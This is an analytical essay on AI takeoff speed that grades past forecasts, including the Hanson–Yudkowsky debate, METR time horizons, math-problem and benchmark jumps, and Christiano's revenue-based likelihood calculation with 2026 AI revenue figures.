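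The same points allow other readings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matches the data quite well. METR cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more like an acceleration. METR found some evidence especially informative, but Anthropic removed most of it from the public report, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between a curve, a jump, and a jump followed by a steeper slope.

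### Scores that rose abruptly

Other measures have risen much more suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an AI reasons in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

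AI Impacts' method can't measure the size of this rise, because it needs at least two earlier data points to define a trend and ARC-AGI-3 was new. The gap of nearly 30 points between the two setups shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Djbinder found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

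The average over those 34 years was less than one problem a year, so 32 problems represent more than 34 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the six months that passed leaves a discontinuity of more than 33 years, which AI Impacts would call substantial. Even if mathematicians had matched their record of four problems every year, 32 would represent eight years of progress, and the discontinuity would be seven and a half years.

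Some of the bunching comes from how companies release results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 problems at once. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that these included 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking. A different release schedule might have spread the results over several months, but not over decades. The results also don't seem to come from one narrow trick. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, although many people had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

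Over roughly the same period, time horizons stayed within months of their trend, while the number of famous problems solved reached a level that its earlier trend would have reached only decades later.

### How steady progress can produce a sudden rise

If a task requires many steps to go right, an AI can improve smoothly at each step while its success on the whole task jumps. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the AI gets each step wrong with probability *e*, its chance of finishing is (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰. The table shows how this chance changes as the error rate repeatedly halves.

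| Error rate per step | Number of steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 0.02% |
| 4% | 17 | 1.7% |
| 2% | 34 | 13% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 0.25% | 277 | 78% |

The middle column is a simple version of a time horizon, and it doubles in every row. The last column stays near zero at first, then climbs from 1.7% to 61% over three halvings of the error rate. A mathematician who posed only 100-step problems would see an AI that was useless for years and then suddenly good, although its error rate had been falling at the same pace throughout.

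Scores rise more gradually on a test with tasks of many different lengths, because AI passes some of them early. They rise most steeply when all the tasks are about equally hard for AI.

A steady rise in ability could explain the increase in ARC-AGI-3 scores. When Epoch AI combines test scores into an index, it assumes that each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on a task by a constant. If the odds on ARC-AGI-3 doubled every month, a score of 1% in March would become 4% in May, 14% in July, 39% in September and 72% in November, close to the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra reached. But two measurements are not enough to show that the odds rose steadily, because a single new model could have produced the same increase.

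Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its agents, so they solved about 9%. If the explanation is right, a modest further improvement should solve a large share of the remaining problems if they are similar to those in the table, but the count will level off if they need something quite different.

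OpenAI has published its own candidate for the underlying ability, which is how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Perplexity measures this, and lower is better. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says groundbreaking results in mathematics began after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76.

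Progress toward this apparent threshold was not steady. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, and that a huge improvement followed in 2026. Some of the sudden progress in mathematics may therefore come from a real speed-up in the models' underlying improvement. Mowshowitz also doubts that the lower perplexity necessarily caused the breakthroughs, since the models were improving in many other ways at the same time.

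### Knowing what to plot

When OpenAI published its graph, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. He also complains that people can always look back and find a quantity that changed smoothly, though they didn't know beforehand that it was the one to watch or what would happen when it reached a given value. Pachocki agrees that it was not obvious in advance where the abilities would appear.

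One commenter on the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that nobody before the atomic bomb would have thought to draw a trend line through the power of explosives, and that we can learn nothing from history about something as strange as AGI. Another commenter called this a wild claim, despite also expecting AGI to differ drastically from past experience.

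A better reply for a gradualist is to name the measure first and then see what happens. METR published its trend in March 2025, so every model since then has been a fair test. The trend has done well, except that progress was faster than the original seven-month doubling time. In January 2026 Cotra used it to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only weeks later, the forecast already seemed too low. But the 27 hours that METR reported in November, using different tasks, is close to Cotra's median.

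Forecasters who expected the trend to change have done less well so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth of about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) accounted for a sizable share of computing spending. In November the pace was still about tenfold a year.

However, a good forecast of time horizons was little help in predicting progress in mathematics. Alberto Romero, in *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), recalls that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt, who follows AI closely, thought the models could handle problems at about contest level. That was out of date by May, when an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, and OpenAI's hundreds of solutions followed in October. Anyone who extended METR's line in January would have forecast time horizons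 roughly correctly but could still have missed these results. Yudkowsky's point holds for the abilities people care about, even though the gradualists can now point to a curve they chose in advance.

### Whether any scale is good enough

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that questions about jumps have no good answer on any existing scale. AI benchmarks lack the equal steps of a temperature scale, where each degree means the same amount of extra heat. A model with a higher score is probably better, but we can't tell from the score how much better. Lewis notes that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is transformative and further gains matter less, while for others only near-perfect reliability is of much use.

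Measuring a jump in years avoids part of this problem, because it compares each metric with its own past. But metrics can progress at very different rates over the same period. OpenAI's perplexity graph looks almost flat from 2023 to late 2025. Over much of that period, the time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about three and a half minutes for the original GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5, a factor of about 60. Most of that progress came from training done after the stage that perplexity measures.

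The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He uses data from inside AI companies to estimate the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time, and gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark-based estimates would predict.

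OpenAI's own data do show rapid growth at lower levels of reliability. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. AI ability seems to be much lower when measured on real work, and Naam may be right that it also rises more slowly where people need high reliability, but the evidence from real work does not show that progress has stopped.

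### What this means for each definition

If continuous takeoff means that time horizons stay near their trend, AI progress has been continuous so far, though it has sped up at least once. If it means that the number of important problems solved stays near its trend, progress in mathematics stopped being continuous in 2026. A forecaster who predicted only "smooth" progress did not specify which definition they meant.

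None of these measures shows a foom in Yudkowsky's sense. Time horizons have grown over months, not hours or weeks, and a high test score is not evidence that one AI is far more capable than every other. The measures also can't show whether Christiano's or Cotra's test has been met, because those tests depend on world output and physical technology.

AI's abilities are still too uneven to date the start of a takeoff as Bostrom defines it. METR found in November that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most measures that show rapid progress use tasks whose answers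 a computer can check, which are also the easiest tasks to train AI on.

Most of the measures stop working above human level. METR's scale depends on timing people as they do the tasks, which was already difficult in January 2026, when METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A task that no human can do has no length on METR's scale. ARC-AGI-3 has a maximum score of 100%, so the test can't measure further improvement once models reach it.

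Open problems have no ceiling at human level, because an AI that solves one has done something no person had managed. But the number solved doesn't show how far beyond people the AI is. A problem may have stayed open because it was slightly or far too hard for mathematicians, or because few had spent much time on it. Perplexity has no ceiling at human level either, and Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when its logarithm falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

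## How have the older predictions been graded?

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky rarely attached a probability or a date to their claims. Graders must therefore first decide what each of them predicted, and they have reached opposite conclusions about who did better.

### Seven claims from the debate

The most detailed attempt is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), an essay on LessWrong. To avoid hand-picking good or bad predictions, the essay takes all its claims from one document, the roughly 700-page collection of the debate, which includes the blog posts, an in-person debate from 2011 and some later summaries. It grades only claims on which strong evidence had since come in, and words each one so that Yudkowsky affirms it and Hanson denies it. The point goes to whichever of them held the view that made the outcome less surprising, which is an informal likelihood ratio without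 numbers.

| Claim | Point goes to |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before whole brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little compared with the right architecture | Unclear |
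| Simple architectures will generalize very well | Unclear, and Yudkowsky may not have claimed it |

Cyc is a huge database of hand-entered facts, such as "Bob works as an engineer", with software that reasons from them. Hanson admired it and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it contained no knowledge about the real world. Today's language models work without it.

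Yudkowsky earns little credit over Hanson on whether emulation or AI would come first, because Hanson thought emulation only marginally more likely. If "marginally" means 55%, Hanson gave AI a 45% chance. An opponent certain of AI would outscore him by log₂(1/0.45), or 1.15 bits. Yudkowsky was not certain, so he gains less than that.

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the variety of AI designs would make it hard for AIs to share what they learned. He thought that even two AIs with the same design, if they learned about apples separately, would store what they learned in forms the other couldn't read. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, which would make sharing easier. Researchers have since converged on neural networks, and mostly on one kind, the transformer. Improvements to the transformer help with speech, images and text.

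Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. Hanson credited recent successes in AI mostly to cheaper hardware, which let people apply old methods on a larger scale. The essay's author thinks Hanson was right about perhaps the central trend of the following years. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train AI doubled every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000.

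The evidence on how much AI depends on human knowledge is mixed. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited this against Hanson. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to progress quickly. Language models, however, learn from a large share of everything people have written. In 2023 the essay left open which kind of system would matter more for general intelligence. The leading AIs of 2026 are still language models, which supports Hanson's view, but much of their recent progress has come from training after the stage in which they learn to predict human text.

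The author concludes that Hanson did a little better, and that someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a tie. Among the five clearer claims, Hanson leads three to two. But his two points about sharing both come largely from the convergence on one architecture. Someone who knew that AIs could share what they had learned would not be very surprised that they could also share improvements. If we count those two claims as one, the score is two to two.

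### Did the essay misread Hanson?

One reader objected that Hanson would not have accepted the positions the essay attributes to him. According to this reader, Hanson thought intelligence would need a lot of custom engineering for different skills, which implies that deep learning couldn't work and explains why he liked Cyc.

There is good evidence for this. Zack Davis, a writer on LessWrong, had presented some of it a year earlier, in a discussion of Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Large language models have clearly proved that wrong. He had also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and feeding data into an architecture is roughly how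 developers build language models.

However, Hanson also wrote that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast mental content and computing resources. He was right that content would matter but wrong about how AI would get it, because he expected people to code much of it by hand until AIs knew enough to read for themselves. A grader will therefore favor Hanson if the test is whether content matters, and Yudkowsky if the test is whether people must enter it first.

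Other readers disputed individual verdicts. One said that two language models can't really exchange what they have learned, except by training one on the other's output. Another said that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, which would be very surprising if Hanson's view were right. A third pointed to research that merges language models by averaging their internal numbers, but conceded that this works only if the models started from a common point.

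On computing power, one reader imagined sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008, and guessed that people would have gotten quite far with the papers alone. If so, algorithms were more of a bottleneck than the essay suggests. But the test doesn't cleanly separate algorithms from hardware, because people with the papers would probably have started by buying more hardware.

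A later reviewer of the essay was harsher, writing that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still seriously disagree about how it turned out after its time is up.

### What the participants and their critics concluded

Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that, judging by what had happened since, he had done better than Hanson. In a separate discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, he cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence against Hanson. He said it had a simpler design and generalized more widely than even he had argued it could, while Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars although no part of the human brain evolved for it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the collection didn't find that argument, so the last claim in the table has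 no clear winner.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the debate. Yudkowsky's main scenario was that a small team in a basement would use deep new insights to build an AI that could reprogram itself. Garfinkel thinks this prediction was extreme and weakly supported. One argument for it was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, but this doesn't show that AI is limited by insight rather than computing power. Since huge amounts of data and computing power have turned out to be central, Garfinkel expects the prediction to fail. He also concedes that Hanson did not foresee deep learning and was wrong about Cyc.

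Garfinkel's clearest examples of failed predictions are older. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and in 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. Those predictions had dates, so it is clear that they failed. But they are about when a technology would arrive, so they are only indirect evidence of how far to trust Yudkowsky on how abruptly AI will take off.

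Garfinkel calls these examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. One critic replied that other thinkers avoid a mixed record mostly by never making big claims. Another was amazed that anyone could look at a decade of deep learning and see Hanson as strongly vindicated. Garfinkel answered that he wasn't defending Hanson's performance as a whole. He later narrowed his point about takeoff, saying that the arguments available in the 2000s had too many gaps to justify great confidence in a sudden takeoff. This could be true even if takeoff turns out to be sudden.

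Christiano gave a mixed verdict in the discussion of Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how far AI would progress, and had also done better on whether general methods would beat engineering for specific domains. Hanson had forecast that human-level AI would take about 300 years, based on asking researchers how far their fields had advanced. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, had estimated 5% progress toward human-level analogical reasoning in 20 years, and at that rate it would take 400 years in total. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell used, and it got nine right.

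Christiano rated Yudkowsky's 2008 views better overall than Hanson's, but he also pointed out that the debate had mainly been about whether a small group could quickly take over the world. By 2022, AI projects cost billions of dollars and were still growing, so this looked even less likely than it had in 2008. A LessWrong developer, habryka, objected that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

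### The village idiot and Einstein

In 2008 Yudkowsky also published a picture that people still argue about. It shows intelligence as a line, with a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, a chimpanzee far below them, and a lot of space above them. He reasoned that the two people have nearly the same brain design and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart.

In 2025 someone on Twitter wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that it was completely wrong to think this gap was tiny. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the gap was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

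Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, then started a thread about this reply on LessWrong. He called the picture the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his allies being very wrong about how AI would go, and said they had never publicly reckoned with it. Adam Scholl objected that Shlegeris had misread the picture. He understood its point to be that the differences in intelligence among people and animals are a poor guide to how much higher intelligence could go, and that recent progress in AI has no bearing on this. Shlegeris agreed, apologized for being sloppy, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had misread himself in the same way.

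Yudkowsky replied that Shlegeris had understood him correctly the first time and had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he hadn't been talking about intelligence above the human level.

Scholl was right about the picture. It has no time axis, so someone who saw only the picture could not say that it had failed. But Yudkowsky knows best what he expected, and he accepted a harsher grade than the picture alone would justify. Christiano had already graded the same expectation in 2022. He guessed that Einstein's brain used only about 10% more computing power than the median person's. But he thought the prediction that mattered was how long software would stay between mediocre and excellent human performance, and that this prediction was doing badly in one domain after another.

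People in the thread disagreed about why the passage from ordinary to brilliant human ability took so long. One explanation was that human ability may vary more than the similarity of human brains suggests. Another was that perhaps language models reached an ordinary human level quickly because they imitate human writing, then slowed down because examples of brilliant work are harder to collect. In that case, the picture might still describe a different kind of AI. Someone pointed out in reply that METR's time horizons show no slowdown after developers stopped relying mainly on imitation.

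### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis

One person in the thread thought newcomers had forgotten how fast a takeoff people used to mean, and quoted an old essay in which Scott Alexander explains what Bostrom and others meant by a "hard takeoff". To illustrate the worry, rather than to make his own forecast, Alexander describes a toy AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1. By February 1, it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun.

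In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the only part of the illustration that has come true. Nobody has started building a ring around the sun, which, unlike the proof, would require enormous progress in physical technology. AI was already past the level of a cow a month before the proof, since OpenAI had announced solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems in early October.

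The proof alone is weak evidence of how abrupt takeoff is, because both the sudden-takeoff view and the gradual-takeoff view predict an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. They differ on how long it takes to get from an AI as smart as a cow to one that can do this, and Alexander's illustration allows 31 days. If a grader decides that AI was as smart as a cow when GPT-2 came out in early 2019, it took nearly eight years, or about 90 times as long. The choice of GPT-2 is debatable, but no reasonable choice would shorten the interval to a month.

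The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against anyone who, like Hanson, expected AI this capable to take centuries. If we treat the proof as Einstein-level work, it also gives a rough end date for the progress Yudkowsky described. AI took between two and two and a half years to reach that level in mathematics, counting from GPT-4o or o1, as Yudkowsky suggested. It has not reached that level in other kinds of work, such as designing new AI evaluations.

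A few years is slow compared with the weeks or hours in Yudkowsky's definition of foom. One participant, who had worked at MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, remembered that people there expected AI to take days, weeks or months to go from doing almost no intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. On the scale of AI's whole history, though, a few years is short, and another participant said that even ten more years would look close to a vertical line.

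### The 2021 conversations

Someone else in the thread had reread part of the 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky and Christiano and graded them quickly. The grader thought Christiano looked mildly better because he had predicted more revenue, investment and other effects before AGI, and a smoother rise in coding ability. Christiano was wrong about the chipmaker Nvidia, but only in an aside. The grader credited Yudkowsky with the Mathematical Olympiad bet but found the rest of his record hard to judge because Yudkowsky mostly declined to make confident predictions.

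This was one person's impression of part of the text, and more careful graders could easily disagree. The part about coding has held up reasonably well, because time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks have stayed within months of their trend.

Some of the two men's 2021 predictions were more specific. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely on ordinary roads, but he worried that existing technology might earn $10 billion in some lightly regulated niche. Christiano also guessed that the value of machine translation would grow by a factor closer to two than to ten each year. With good revenue figures, a grader could say who was closer on each prediction. But neither gave a probability,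 so the grader would have to guess how many bits "pretty surprised" should count for.

### Picking claims, wording them and scoring silence

The central claim of the 2008 debate, that one AI will rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, is not among the seven in the table. The essay's author left it out because there was not yet strong evidence either way. Omitting it makes the grading fairer in one sense, but means the score covers only side issues. Christiano and Garfinkel both gave the central claim a lot of weight and thought events were going against Yudkowsky on it. The choice of claims also affects what people accept as evidence. One critic complained that Jotto999 refused to count Yudkowsky's unscored successes as a track record but welcomed Garfinkel's list of failures, which were also unscored. A panel with agreed rules could at least settle the list of claims before anyone saw the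 results.

The wording of a claim can reverse the verdict on it, even when everyone agrees on the claim's source. Yudkowsky said that about ten insights, or maybe one or two important ones, separated AI from human-level intelligence. Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. If the question is how AI progresses, the essay's author favors Hanson, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in many little ways. If "few insights" means that a simple design will be enough, the author favors Yudkowsky. One reader rejected the verdict for Hanson, arguing that the transformer was a single simple idea and that GPT-4 was mostly GPT-3 with a lot more computing power.

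A vague remark can also be claimed as a prediction after the fact. In April 2022, after forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for a weak form of AGI about five years earlier, Yudkowsky asked whether it would be saner to forecast what their forecast would be in three years. A month later the date moved by about as much again, and he claimed a successful advance prediction. Eli Tyre, another LessWrong user, replied that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Such forecasts are also volatile. A commenter called artifex noted that the date on a separate Metaculus question, about general AI, went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, and later back to 2038. Almost anyone would have expected the date to move five years earlier at some point in three years, so predicting that deserves very little credit.

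The reverse problem is how to score someone who makes no predictions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten claims an 80% chance, and eight come true. The total logarithmic score is 8 × log₂ 0.8 + 2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −7.2. A second forecaster who makes no predictions gets a total of 0, which is a better score.

| How the grader treats silence | Second forecaster's score | First forecaster's lead |
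|---|---|---|
| As 50% on every claim | −10 | 2.8 bits |
| As agreement, at 80% | −7.2 | 0 bits |
| As disagreement, at 20% | −19.2 | 12 bits |

If the grader simply leaves the silent forecaster out, only the first forecaster has any errors on record, although the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

In the quick grade of the 2021 conversations, Christiano gains from predicting more investment and smoother progress only if Yudkowsky thought those things less likely. Yudkowsky said then that both would tend to forecast the near future by extending straight lines. Christiano suspected that they really did disagree, but said that if they didn't, Yudkowsky shouldn't come back in five years and point out how much the world looked the way he had said. By the same reasoning, if they agreed, Christiano would get no credit over Yudkowsky for those predictions.

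## Can a forecast of sudden takeoff lose credit before takeoff happens?

Writing on LessWrong in 2023, Christiano proposed a way to score the sudden-takeoff view, even though its supporters had mostly declined to make forecasts. He asked how much money AI would earn before takeoff, meaning the point when AI could double world output every year. On the gradual-takeoff view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. On the sudden-takeoff view they will earn less, but nobody had said how much less, so Christiano chose a range himself. It ran from $10 million a year, which might fit a project run by ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just below his own prediction.

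He wanted early evidence. On both views, AI will have little effect on total output until fairly close to takeoff, so his test of whether a four-year doubling comes first can't distinguish them until then.

### From revenue to odds

Christiano spread the sudden-takeoff view's probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase in revenue gets the same share. There are six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion, and each gets one sixth. If the range runs from *L* to *U*, and revenue has reached *R*, then the sudden-takeoff view's probability of getting that far without a takeoff is

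*P* = log(*U*/*R*) / log(*U*/*L*)

At $1 billion, revenue has completed two of the six steps and four remain, so *P* is 2/3. If, under the gradual-takeoff view, revenue was certain to get this far first, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 2/3, or 3 to 2 in that view's favor, which is 0.58 bits. At $100 billion, two steps remain, so *P* is 1/3 and the ratio is 3 to 1, or 1.58 bits.

Christiano guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. He thought that was already enough for someone who had trusted the gradual and sudden views equally to move to 60% for gradual takeoff and 40% for sudden takeoff. At $100 billion, he thought, that person should move to 75% for gradual and 25% for sudden.

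The 1 in the numerator of Christiano's calculation hides an assumption that the gradual-takeoff view gave the observation a probability of one. This makes sense if the claim is only that AI will pass through every lower level of revenue on its way to a gradual takeoff, but less sense if the claim is that AI would earn $100 billion a year by 2026, because a gradualist could easily have expected progress to stall. If the gradual-takeoff view had given the observation only an 80% chance, the ratio at $100 billion would be 2.4 to 1.

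One reader pointed out that people who think AGI is impossible gain credit in the same way, since they didn't expect a takeoff by now either. The calculation lowers the credit of the sudden-takeoff view but doesn't show which rival view should gain it.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thought the procedure was invalid. He thought takeoff would probably be fast by his own definition, with less than two years between widespread knowledge of roughly how AGI algorithms work and takeoff. But he didn't think large language models were an early form of AGI, so in his view Christiano was asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make, noticing that the theory of sudden takeoff doesn't predict this, and then treating an even spread over six orders of magnitude as the theory's prediction.

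Byrnes compared this to using the law of conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law doesn't predict any half-life, so it would be wrong to say that it implicitly predicts one between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, with equal probability for each power of ten, and then to count the measured value against the law.

Byrnes distinguished the law of conservation of energy from the whole worldview of a physicist who believes it. The physicist would use the law to predict the total energy of tritium's decay products, but would use other beliefs about nuclear physics to predict tritium's half-life. A bad half-life prediction would therefore be no reason to doubt conservation of energy. Similarly, Byrnes would forecast AI revenue by looking at what current systems do, how they might improve and how big the markets are. He wouldn't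 use his belief in sudden takeoff, and he objected to others attributing a forecast to him.

Christiano answered that the analogy fails once a theory includes a claim about takeoff speed. If AI that falls short of AGI transforms the world first, takeoff was gradual, and AGI was not the event people should have been preparing for. Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff must therefore expect earlier systems to have a limited effect. Christiano accepted that the limit might be high, in which case the sudden-takeoff view would lose no credit until AI revenue approached it. The only realistic way he saw to avoid any predictions about existing systems was to expect AGI so soon that earlier AI wouldn't have time to grow.

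Byrnes suggested that AI short of AGI might eventually matter about as much as the internet or the printing press and then level off, without much changing how people should prepare for AGI. Christiano said this was fine, but asked where Byrnes expected it to level off, and what principle would make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

Byrnes replied that nobody reasonable would have put the limit below $1 billion, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. He thought the gradual-takeoff view's prediction that AI would become a billion-dollar industry was obvious, and that people should pay attention to its controversial prediction, that the industry would grow to something like $100 trillion. Christiano didn't find the billion-dollar prediction so obvious. He said people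 couldn't have been sure beforehand that training a network to imitate human text would produce something able to handle customer support or write useful code.

Each of them is partly right. A claim that takeoff will be sudden limits how much earlier AI can earn, but it doesn't determine how to distribute probability among the amounts below that limit. Nearly all the credit in Christiano's calculation comes from that distribution.

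### Changing the range

The table below repeats the calculation for other forecasts that a supporter of sudden takeoff might have made. Each number is the likelihood ratio in favor of the gradual-takeoff view, still assuming that revenue was certain to get this far under that view.

| Where the sudden-takeoff view puts its probability | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
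| Evenly from $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Evenly from $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All between $1 trillion and $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half below $1 billion, half evenly from there to $10 trillion | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Christiano offered the $100 trillion ceiling as a more generous alternative. It lowers the ratio at $100 billion only from 3 to 2.3. The third row includes the concession Byrnes wanted for the translation market, which lowers the ratio to 2.

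With all its probability above $1 trillion, the sudden-takeoff view has lost no credit yet. Above that point it would lose credit quickly. The odds would be 2 to 1 against it at about $3.2 trillion, and it would have no probability left at $10 trillion. Someone could honestly have held this view in 2023, but they would have had to be sure that AI would become a trillion-dollar industry before takeoff, which was then a bold forecast. The view also fits badly with Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario of a small team in a basement. The last row is closer to that scenario, and there the odds favor the gradual-takeoff view by 4 to 1.

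The same revenue can therefore be worth anything from zero to two bits at $100 billion, depending on a forecast that nobody wrote down.

### Revenue in 2026

Christiano also expected AI revenue to reach $10 billion in two or three years, if not sooner. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. Their combined revenue passed $10 billion during 2025, so his guess was good. By August 2026 it was $105 billion.

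These figures are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion through November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together they come to about $131 billion. Multiplying the two companies' third-quarter revenue by four gives a lower total of $108 billion. Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

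China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye.

With Christiano's original range, the likelihood ratio is 3.1 for $108 billion, 3.2 for $131 billion, and 3.5 for $200 billion. The gradual-takeoff view has therefore gained between 1.6 and 1.8 bits, about one of them since the 2023 calculation.

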